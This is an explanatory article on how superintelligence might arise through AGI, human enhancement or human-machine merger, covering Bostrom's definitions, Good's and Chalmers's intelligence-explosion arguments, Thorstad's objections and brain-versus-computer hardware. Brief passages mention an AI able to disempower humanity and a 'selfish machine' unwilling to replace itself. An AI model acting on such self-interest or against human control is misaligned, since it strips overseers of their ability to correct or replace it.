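# Routes to superintelligence: artificial general intelligence, human enhancement and human-machine merger

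## What superintelligence means and which routes to it have been proposed

Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of the best human minds in almost every field. No person or machine has it yet. Most writers expect it to come from an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, that keeps improving past human level. Others expect or would prefer it to come from people. Human enhancement would raise the intelligence of biological people, for example through embryo selection, gene editing or drugs. Human-machine merger would join a person and a computer, through an implant or close collaboration, so that the two think or act as one.

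### Bostrom's definition

Discussions of superintelligence usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect that is far cleverer than even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. He allowed that this intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured cortical tissue (brain tissue grown in a laboratory dish). In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and he left open how it would be implemented and whether it would be conscious.

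Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to be general, because it has to excel in virtually all domains, but does not require it to be artificial. If gene editing one day produced a person who greatly exceeded everyone else in virtually all domains, that person would be superintelligent without any AI being involved. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to enhance people, quote Bostrom's passage, including the part that leaves the route open, yet write a few lines later that superintelligence in the strict sense entails a form of AGI. The statement "superintelligence is an AGI that surpasses us" is a claim about the route, and events could prove it false. It is true by definition only of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is superintelligence in the form of an AI system or a collection of AI systems. The term "ultraintelligent machine", which the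 mathematician I. J. Good used in the 1960s, did specify a machine.

The definition excludes specialized machines and organizations. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, far surpassed people at one game but could do nothing else. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom excluded them in 1998 because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

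American officials now use the word in another sense. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Trump's science adviser has 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. For now, the official term covers any AI system, including chess programs, whether or not it surpasses people.

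### Speed, collective and quality forms

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways an intellect can exceed ours. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the *Speed superintelligence* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site whose wiki follows Bostrom's book. For example, a digital copy of a human mind that ran a thousand times faster than the original would get through a year of thinking in just under nine hours.

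According to the EA Forum, Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. An example might be a million AI systems, each about as able as a human researcher, dividing a scientific field among them. This definition allows groups to count as superintelligences, which Bostrom's 1998 definition did not, but no present-day company or university qualifies because none vastly outperforms every current cognitive system.

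Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The standard illustration is the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee could not work out algebra even with unlimited time, and a quality superintelligence would exceed us roughly as much as we exceed the chimpanzee. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had already drawn much the same distinction in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He called fast thinking alone "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought speculation about superintelligence relied too heavily on the fast-thinking model.

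The collective form may not be separate from the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argues that a comparably fast single mind could do anything a collective could, at least as well. A collective needs tasks that can be split into parallel parts, it loses effort to communication, and its members work no faster than before. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one person would. Groups do combine different people's knowledge, but a single fast mind could also try varied approaches in turn.

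Bostrom thought the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do straight away, but share the same "indirect reach", because any one of them could in time build the others. If he is right, a route only has to produce one form good enough to do the remaining research, even if it isn't the strongest.

### How far above human level

Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" sets no threshold, and authors also disagree on the human level from which to measure. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, collected definitions of AGI and found no agreed one. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks. None of these definitions specifies whether the human is the best performer,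 an average one or someone picked at random. The distance between AGI and superintelligence therefore depends partly on how an author defines AGI. A system that meets OpenAI's definition, for example, has already surpassed the people it competes with.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published the most concrete attempt to fix both ends. In Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, AGI means the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The underlying yardstick is a measure of general intelligence that two of the co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007:

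Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ a task. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward on that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. The sum runs over all computable tasks, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple tasks more weight than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues do not try to. They take it to show that intelligence lies on a continuum with no natural point where AGI stops and ASI begins, so the threshold is a matter of choice.

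They set a high threshold for ASI. On virtually all tasks, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It should also be at least ten times faster than the experts, which means doing hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work in about one year. The definition specifies a date because people with better tools can do more, and a group free to use any technology could in principle meet every challenge by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. A system that matched experts at everything but surpassed them at nothing would fall between the two definitions. The definition allows a single ASI to consist of millions of running copies.

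The same authors considered and dropped another definition, "human obsolescence", under which an AI counts as ASI once it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They judged that this would set the bar even higher, perhaps much higher if people can use AI to amplify themselves. They also thought the definition misleading, since people would still be needed to direct such a system towards results that people value.

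Genewein and colleagues wrote about AI only, but their DeepMind standard can also be applied to the human routes. Whether an enhanced person counts as superintelligent then depends heavily on the definition used. A single person far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived might satisfy Bostrom's 1998 wording, but would fail the DeepMind standard because one brain working at biological speed cannot match a whole research field. A large, well-organised population of such people might meet it.

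### The lists of routes

Vinge described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up" on their own, or large computer networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that users could reasonably be considered superhuman, or biological science might improve the human intellect directly. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the human-computer routes "intelligence amplification" and thought them much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He recommended projects such as chess teams of people and programs. For the longer term, he discussed direct links into the brain and experiments giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

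Bostrom's 2014 book lists five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The list is mostly a tidier version of Vinge's. Brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it, are the surgical form of Vinge's intimate interfaces. Adding organisations to Vinge's networks brings in groups that use hardly any machinery. The main addition is whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the working of a particular scanned brain.

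The DeepMind list, by Genewein and colleagues, describes four pathways from AGI to ASI: making AGI larger, finding a new kind of AI, combining many AI systems into collectives, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. All four begin where Bostrom's first path reaches human level, so the list subdivides that route and does not assess whether his other routes would succeed.

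Sorting the main proposals by who does the thinking, and on what material, gives the following picture.

| Route | Who thinks | Material | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that passes human level | One AI system | Digital hardware | Whole brain emulation: a human mind on a computer |
| Human enhancement | A biological person | Brain tissue | Cultured cortical tissue: biological, but not a person |
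| Human-machine merger | A person and a computer together | Brain tissue and digital hardware | A person who only consults an AI |
| Intelligence that emerges from many machines | A group of AI systems | Digital hardware | One AI running as millions of copies; a network that includes its users |

Emulation is hard to classify because the mind would be human but would run on a machine. It also overlaps with ordinary AI. In a 2014 essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, Bostrom predicted that work on emulation would spill over into "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some principles from the brain without copying any particular brain, before anyone had a faithful copy.

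The line around merger is harder to draw, because nearly everyone already works with computers. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements, which change a person's own functioning, from tools, which help produce a result without changing it. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic without making its user better at it. By that reasoning, a person who passes questions to a far more capable AI and reads out the replies has not merged with it, and the case belongs in the first row of the table. The obsolescence test that the DeepMind group set aside helps identify such cases, because if the person and the AI together do no better than the AI alone, the AI is doing the thinking.

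### Questions to keep apart

Writers on the subject often conflate what superintelligence is, which route would reach it, and whether it would dominate people. A recent American bill does so in its opening definition. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced the proposal on 3 September 2026. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts an AI system as superintelligent on either of two grounds. The first is that its capabilities match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify it to reach that level, a condition that AGI alone would meet. The second is that the system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which makes domination part of the meaning. Legislators who want to stop a technology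 have reason to define it broadly and to include its early forms, but under this definition nobody can ask whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, because a system may qualify solely by being dangerous.

Fletcher and Khan describe Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" as capability far beyond human performance "in service of people". The term is flawed because it includes the reassuring assumption that such a system would serve people.

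These questions are separate, so any combination of answers is possible. An AI might meet DeepMind's standard for superintelligence and remain under human control, or one well short of that standard might do enormous harm. The question of domination also applies to human enhancement. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, but he conceded that doing it for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

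Each route raises intelligence in steps, such as a new AI model, a better implant or another generation of selected embryos. The routes can be compared by how much intelligence one step adds, how long it takes, whether the resulting AI or enhanced person can carry out the next step, and the highest level of intelligence the route could reach.

The gain from each step has to be considered together with the time the step takes. If every step adds 10 per cent to some measure of ability, a century of yearly steps multiplies the starting level nearly 14,000 times, while a century with one step per human generation of 25 years multiplies it by less than 1.5. These figures only show how much the length of a step matters, since ability has no agreed unit and *Superintelligence 5* points out that it is unclear what multiplying the quality of an intellect would mean.

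Progress becomes self-reinforcing if the intelligence that a route produces can make the next improvement. Vinge expected a runaway because minds greater than ours would create still greater ones in even less time. An AI that is good at AI research fits this description. A person with enhanced intelligence fits it less well, because they may go on to improve something other than people. In his essay for The Conversation, Bostrom argued that smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science and so bring forward the day when machines overtake us. He still favoured enhancement because he thought more competent people would manage the transition better.

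In the same essay, Bostrom wrote that the ultimate limits of information processing are far higher for machines than for a biological cortex, however much the cortex is enhanced. On his view, enhanced people could meet his 1998 definition of superintelligence and still fall far short of what machines might later reach. Genewein and colleagues add that machines also have limits, set by physics and by the inherent difficulty of some computations, and that even an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

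## The argument from human-level AI to far superhuman AI

The main argument that AI could go far beyond human level is that an AI able to design AI could improve on its own design. I. J. Good made this argument as early as 1959 in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he imagined people using a good enough machine to design an even better one. The standard version comes from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many authors date to 1965.

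### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Later authors often omit the condition at the end of his sentence, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

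*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, reconstructs the reasoning as follows. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine people could design. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best they could design, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. This does not establish how much better each new machine will be, and the improvements could shrink so that intelligence keeps rising but never gets far above the human level. Most of the later dispute is about the size of the improvements.

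*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes how Good thought the process would start. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

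### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers wanted to set the argument out so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step failed. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what most authors mean by AGI. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each holds only "absent defeaters":

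1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion's timescale is also centuries. Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 above one half.

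A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to build AI would count. Chalmers restricts the term this way because the conclusion would be trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence.

He supports the first premise with two arguments. The emulation argument holds that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. If people become able to simulate that machine closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior, and the simulation counts as AI, then there will be AI unless a defeater prevents it. The evolutionary argument holds that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

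The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human thought goes beyond anything a conventional computer program can do. Chalmers answers that the argument does not require a conventional computer. If the brain uses unusual physical processes, engineers could build devices that use them too. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He cannot rule out that something nonphysical steers the brain and cannot be copied, but he sees little evidence for it.

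The evolutionary argument turned out to be weaker than the emulation argument. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a selection effect. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so we would find ourselves on such a planet even if the evolution of intelligence were extremely unlikely. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence that it is not. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on the original article, Chalmers gave emulation the primary role and evolution a secondary one. He guessed that simulating individual brain cells and their connections very well would take until the end of this century. He allowed a second century for any remaining structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. He used emulation only to show that AI is possible within centuries. Machine learning, which he also thought a possible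 route to AI, could produce it sooner.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers argues that human-level AI will not be a dead end, although in principle it could be. His argument relies on extendible methods, which are ways of making intelligent systems that can easily be improved to make more intelligent ones. If such a method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and doing so will yield AI+. Both steps follow from the definition, so the second premise depends on whether the method that first produces AI is extendible.

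Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same mind. Emulated researchers running on fast hardware or in large numbers might still find a route to AI+, and programmers might modify them to be more intelligent. In those cases, however, the research or the modification raises the intelligence, and emulation only supplies the starting point.

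Machine learning looks much more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer. An Alignment Forum entry on the extensibility argument cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's list of features that would make a human-level AI easy to extend. For example, it could be given more computing power, and it would be easy to copy and edit. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the second premise needs only a small extension, enough to get from AI to AI+, and that he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods after that.

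Someone could still hold that human intelligence is at or near the maximum, or that humans can design AI that matches their own intelligence but not AI that exceeds it. Chalmers thinks either would be a surprising coincidence. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he said that all the human minds that have ever existed occupy "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds.

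Chalmers says only that genetic enhancement could perhaps turn reproduction into an extendible method. By his definition it plausibly would for at least a few rounds, since a clinic that could select or edit embryos for higher intelligence could do better as knowledge of the relevant genes improved. Some writers expect far more. The subtitle of David Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), listed in the EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* entry, predicts "recursively self-improving organic robots" that will modify their own source code. But extendibility supports only the second premise. A runaway also requires enhanced people to get better at enhancement in proportion to their gain in intelligence. They have to grow up before they can start, so genetic enhancement could be extendible and still be a slow way to drive an explosion.

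### Compounding and shrinking gains

The third premise takes the argument from slightly superhuman AI to far superhuman AI. Chalmers uses AI₁ for the first AI+, AI₀ for its creator, whether human or artificial, and δ for the difference in intelligence between them. He defines each later system, AIₙ₊₁, as one created by AIₙ and more intelligent than it by at least δ. If every system can create the next, intelligence rises by at least δ each time and must eventually reach the level of AI++.

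The claim that every system can create the next is the weak point. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He treats δ as a ratio so that an opponent cannot accept endless gains but deny that they add up to a large increase. Suppose human level is 100 on some scale, AI++ is a hundred times that, and the first step is a gain of 10 per cent. The table compares a series that keeps gaining 10 per cent with Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, in which the gain halves each time (10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on).

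| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 121.4 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With a steady gain, the series passes a hundred times human level at the 49th generation, which agrees with Chalmers's formula, the logarithm of 100 to the base δ (here 1.1). With halving gains, it never passes 122. There is no intelligence explosion in the second column, even though every system in it is more intelligent than its creator, as Good's reasoning requires.

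Diminishing returns need not produce a ceiling. If the gains fell more gently, from 10 per cent to a half of that, then a third of it, a quarter and so on, intelligence would grow without limit. In practice there would still be a ceiling, because intelligence would take more than 600 generations to double and about 60 billion billion to increase a hundredfold.

Chalmers's argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold for only one type of AI that people can build, and only over enough generations, 49 in this example.

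Whether AI++ comes "soon after" then depends on the length of a generation. If each takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years. At 25 years each, the length of a human generation, they take more than twelve centuries. Chalmers expects AI generations to get shorter because AI+ will run on faster hardware. In his limiting case, the designers need two years of their own working time for each generation and every new generation runs twice as fast. Successive generations therefore take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physics rules out the infinite version, but Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

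### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for proportionality. He argues that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what gets designed. His example is the gap between Alan Turing and an average person, which made the difference "between a computer and nothing of importance". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment, the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the key assumption resting on intuition.

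Thorstad argues more broadly that growth would slow long before AI++. He considers sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude improbable from the outset, so he thinks its defenders need strong evidence. Research also tends to get harder as it goes on. For every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the old rate only because the industry devoted more people and money to research. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

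Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation as much as they like but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole runs at most ten times faster. New chip factories and power supplies take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom. He also cites research by Thompson and colleagues that found exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, a claim he expects many readers to find implausible.

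Some of these objections have replies. A linear gain can be large or small depending on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had already noted that almost any explosion disappears if intelligence is measured on a sufficiently compressed scale, and he asked for a measure that fits our intuitive judgements. Nobody has supplied one precise enough to settle the matter. The semiconductor record also supports both sides. Research got harder, but progress continued because effort grew to match, and copying an AI is an easy way to add effort. Whether effort would grow faster than difficulty is an empirical question about AI research.

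Chalmers had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, that is, a reason intelligence might not amplify itself at all. He answered that designers can jump to a very different kind of system instead of improving in small steps, and that a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects even if the quality of intelligence stopped improving. In 2012 he imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He wrote that it would be many levels beyond us even if its algorithms were close to the best possible.

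Thorstad's criticisms count much more against the third premise than against the second. He accepts that early research often shows constant or increasing growth, and that diminishing returns may not be a serious problem for work that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Moderately superhuman AI could therefore arrive even if he is right. He also calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Growth at that rate would still eventually reach AI++, but not within decades of AI+.

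### Is intelligence one quantity?

The argument so far treats intelligence as a single thing that can be measured in both people and machines. After a talk by Chalmers, a critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. His 2010 article does define them, though only in terms of "more intelligent than". Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single property, or that a measure developed for people is meaningful for machines.

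Chalmers replies by restating the argument without the concept of intelligence. His version requires an ability, G, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. It also requires a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability and H some form of reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then G explodes and H rises with it.

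This answers the objection, but it requires a separate claim to be true of every ability that matters. Chalmers says a link with the capacity to do science is more plausible than a link with the capacity to be happy. An explosion in programming ability might leave a system no better at negotiating or waging war. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires excellence in virtually all domains, so AI++ in his sense would need many of these links to hold. Chalmers calls failures of these links correlation obstacles. He suggests that some could be overcome, because a system that is excellent at programming but poor at diplomacy might still be able to build another system that is good at diplomacy.

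In the 2012 symposium, Dennett raised the related worry that any measure of intelligence people devise will centre on human concerns and distort what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

### Other replies to the symposium

By Chalmers's count, about seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical, but only three of those engaged with his premises in detail. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a higher computational class, and that AI++ would have to belong to such a class. Chalmers answered that computational class does not determine intelligence. Mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within the same class as ordinary computers, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the limit of intelligence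 possible within it.

The engineer Igor Aleksander thought that designing a system more intelligent than us would require complete knowledge of our own psychology. Chalmers replied that learning or artificial evolution could produce a mind that its makers do not fully understand. In *Introduction*, an overview of the symposium, Awret (2012) reports that Aleksander also expected diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers nevertheless remarked that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might largely determine whether his argument succeeds.

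The economist Robin Hanson made the opposite objection, that ordinary growth would lead to superintelligence anyway. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and culture keeps adding to what people can do together. Chalmers pointed out that three points per decade comes to 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people at the level of AI+, but it is far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

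A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested what may be the best test of Good's reasoning. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, yet there has never been one. Chalmers thinks this argument probably fails because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because the capacity of the brain limits what teaching can do. A defender of Good therefore has to show that designing AI is different. The clearest difference is in hardware, since a designer can enlarge a computer but a teacher cannot enlarge a pupil's brain. It is much less clear that a designer who is 10 per cent better would produce an AI that is 10 per cent better at designing AI.

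### What could stop it

The structural and correlational obstacles considered so far would make one of the premises false, but defeaters would not, because the argument allows for them. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational types.

Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in his 2012 commentary, argued that humanity may well destroy itself before any intelligence explosion, and Chalmers classed this as a defeater. Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but he expected foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

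Motivational defeaters are disinclination and active prevention, and Chalmers considers them the most likely kind of defeater. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026 would be an example if Congress passed and enforced it. When Chalmers discussed this subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

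AI+ systems might also be unwilling to create successors, either because they decide it is against their interests or because their designers made them averse to it. Good anticipated this problem in 1962. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, but that people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger.

### What follows for AI and for the other routes

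The argument gives good reason to think that human-level AI built by an extendible method, such as machine learning, would not stay at human level for long. It supports far superhuman AI only if proportionality holds over dozens of generations, and neither Chalmers nor Thorstad has direct evidence about what happens above human level. Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

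Chalmers's argument shows less about the other routes than it seems to, partly because he uses "artificial" broadly. He counts an emulated brain as AI, and any thinking system with non-biological components as artificial, including people with brain implants and people whose minds extend into their technology. Such a person would be AI+ by his definition if they became intelligent enough. His conclusion that there will be AI++ could therefore come true through human-machine merger, without an independent AGI.

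Enhanced people might also start an intelligence explosion by finding methods of enhancement that unenhanced people could not. Chalmers suspects that this would be at best a first stage, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit what it can do. His three premises don't support these claims about brains. Good wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women". He bet that there was no ceiling, but added that if there was one, it might last only until those people began working on it.

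## How computers and brains differ as hardware for thought

Many writers expect machines to become more intelligent than enhanced people could, because computer hardware is faster than brain tissue and easier to enlarge. Bostrom's 2014 book gives the usual figures. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange optical signals at the speed of light, two and a half million times faster.

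### Clock speed and the speed of thought

These ratios do not mean that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person, because a processor does very little in one cycle, while the brain has about 86 billion neurons working at the same time. Nobody knows how many operations a computer would need to reproduce one second of their activity, but Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, cites a median estimate of 10^18. Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* appeared, could perform about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second. If that estimate is right, Frontier could have run a simulated brain at about 1.7 times the speed of a real one, if anyone had known how to build the simulation.

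Human thought is also far slower than the speed of the brain's parts would suggest. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that people handle only about 10 bits of information a second, whether typing, memorising playing cards or competing at video games. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about that much. The brain processes a whole visual scene in parallel, but deliberate thought deals with one thing at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another.

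A machine without this bottleneck could be much faster at some tasks than a simulated brain. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The computer works directly on a compact representation of the list, while the person handles each item through slow, general-purpose thinking.

Signal speed matters mainly because it limits the practical size of a brain or computer. In a hundredth of a second, a nerve signal travels at most 1.2 metres, while light travels 3,000 kilometres. Signals would take longer to cross a brain much larger than ours, but they could cross a computer the size of a large building in less time than nerve signals take to cross a human brain.

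### Six advantages of digital hardware

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. They compare AI only with ordinary people. The table extends their comparison to the other routes.

| Advantage of AI | Enhanced brain | Person with an implant | Emulated brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | No | Probably little | Yes, if it runs faster |
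| Processing speed | Little | Only for work passed to the computer | Yes |
| Working memory and memorisation | Somewhat | External storage | Only if programmers modify it |
| Independence from particular hardware | No | The implant only | Yes |
| Lossless copying | Genes only | The implant's software only | Yes |
| Sharing of learned experience | No | No | Partly |

Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. A person enhanced by drugs or better genes would still have the same eyes, ears and hands. An implant bypasses these, but that helps only if the brain forms thoughts faster than the body can express them. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with an implant would still communicate at about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) likewise suggests that the brain's ability to form its next decision may grow more slowly than the number of electrodes.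 An emulated brain would have the same limit, but if it ran a thousand times faster, it would also communicate a thousand times faster.

Engineers can use more computing power to make an AI run faster or work on more things at once. Biology leaves much less room for this. According to Sandberg, neurons firing more than about three times a second on average would use more energy than the brain normally consumes, and blood flow can carry away little extra heat. Enhancement might organise a brain better, but it could not make the brain run much faster without more energy and cooling.

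AI models have memorised large parts of the internet. People are limited less by storage than by how fast they take things in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, could hold at most 50 terabytes. Yet a person who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night for a century, would gather less than 4 gigabytes. People might also learn in ways that bypass conscious perception, but Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of how this could add much. An implant could give someone access to a vast library, but they would still have to consult it a little at a time. A brain emulation would start with the working memory of the person scanned, and enlarging that memory would mean changing the structure of the mind.

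An AI can move to a new computer, pause for years or restart from a backup. A copy of it includes both its code, which Genewein and colleagues compare to DNA, and its memory, which they compare to a lifetime's experience. Cloning a person copies only the DNA, so a clone of a great mathematician would have to learn mathematics from the beginning, while a copy of a brain emulation would keep what the original had learned.

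AI systems can also record their experiences and replay them to one another, and identical copies can pool the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. Brains cannot do this because each is wired differently, and an implant would not change that. Emulations of the same person would start with identical wiring but acquire different memories, and nobody knows how to merge them. Sharing has limits even for AI. Genewein and colleagues note that records of another agent's decisions may not contain enough information about cause and effect for a system to learn to make good decisions.

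### Training a second expert and copying a model

Suppose a company has one excellent specialist and needs another. A school-leaver might need ten years of university and professional training, and experienced people would have to spend time teaching them. Twenty people could train in parallel, but each would still need ten years.

Now suppose the specialist is an AI model. *Hostages* (2026) puts the size of the largest networks at 10^11 to 10^12 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about four and a half hours. The company also needs computers to run the copy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a twentyfold increase in the number of artificial researchers would take hours if operators diverted existing machines, or weeks if they had to install new ones.

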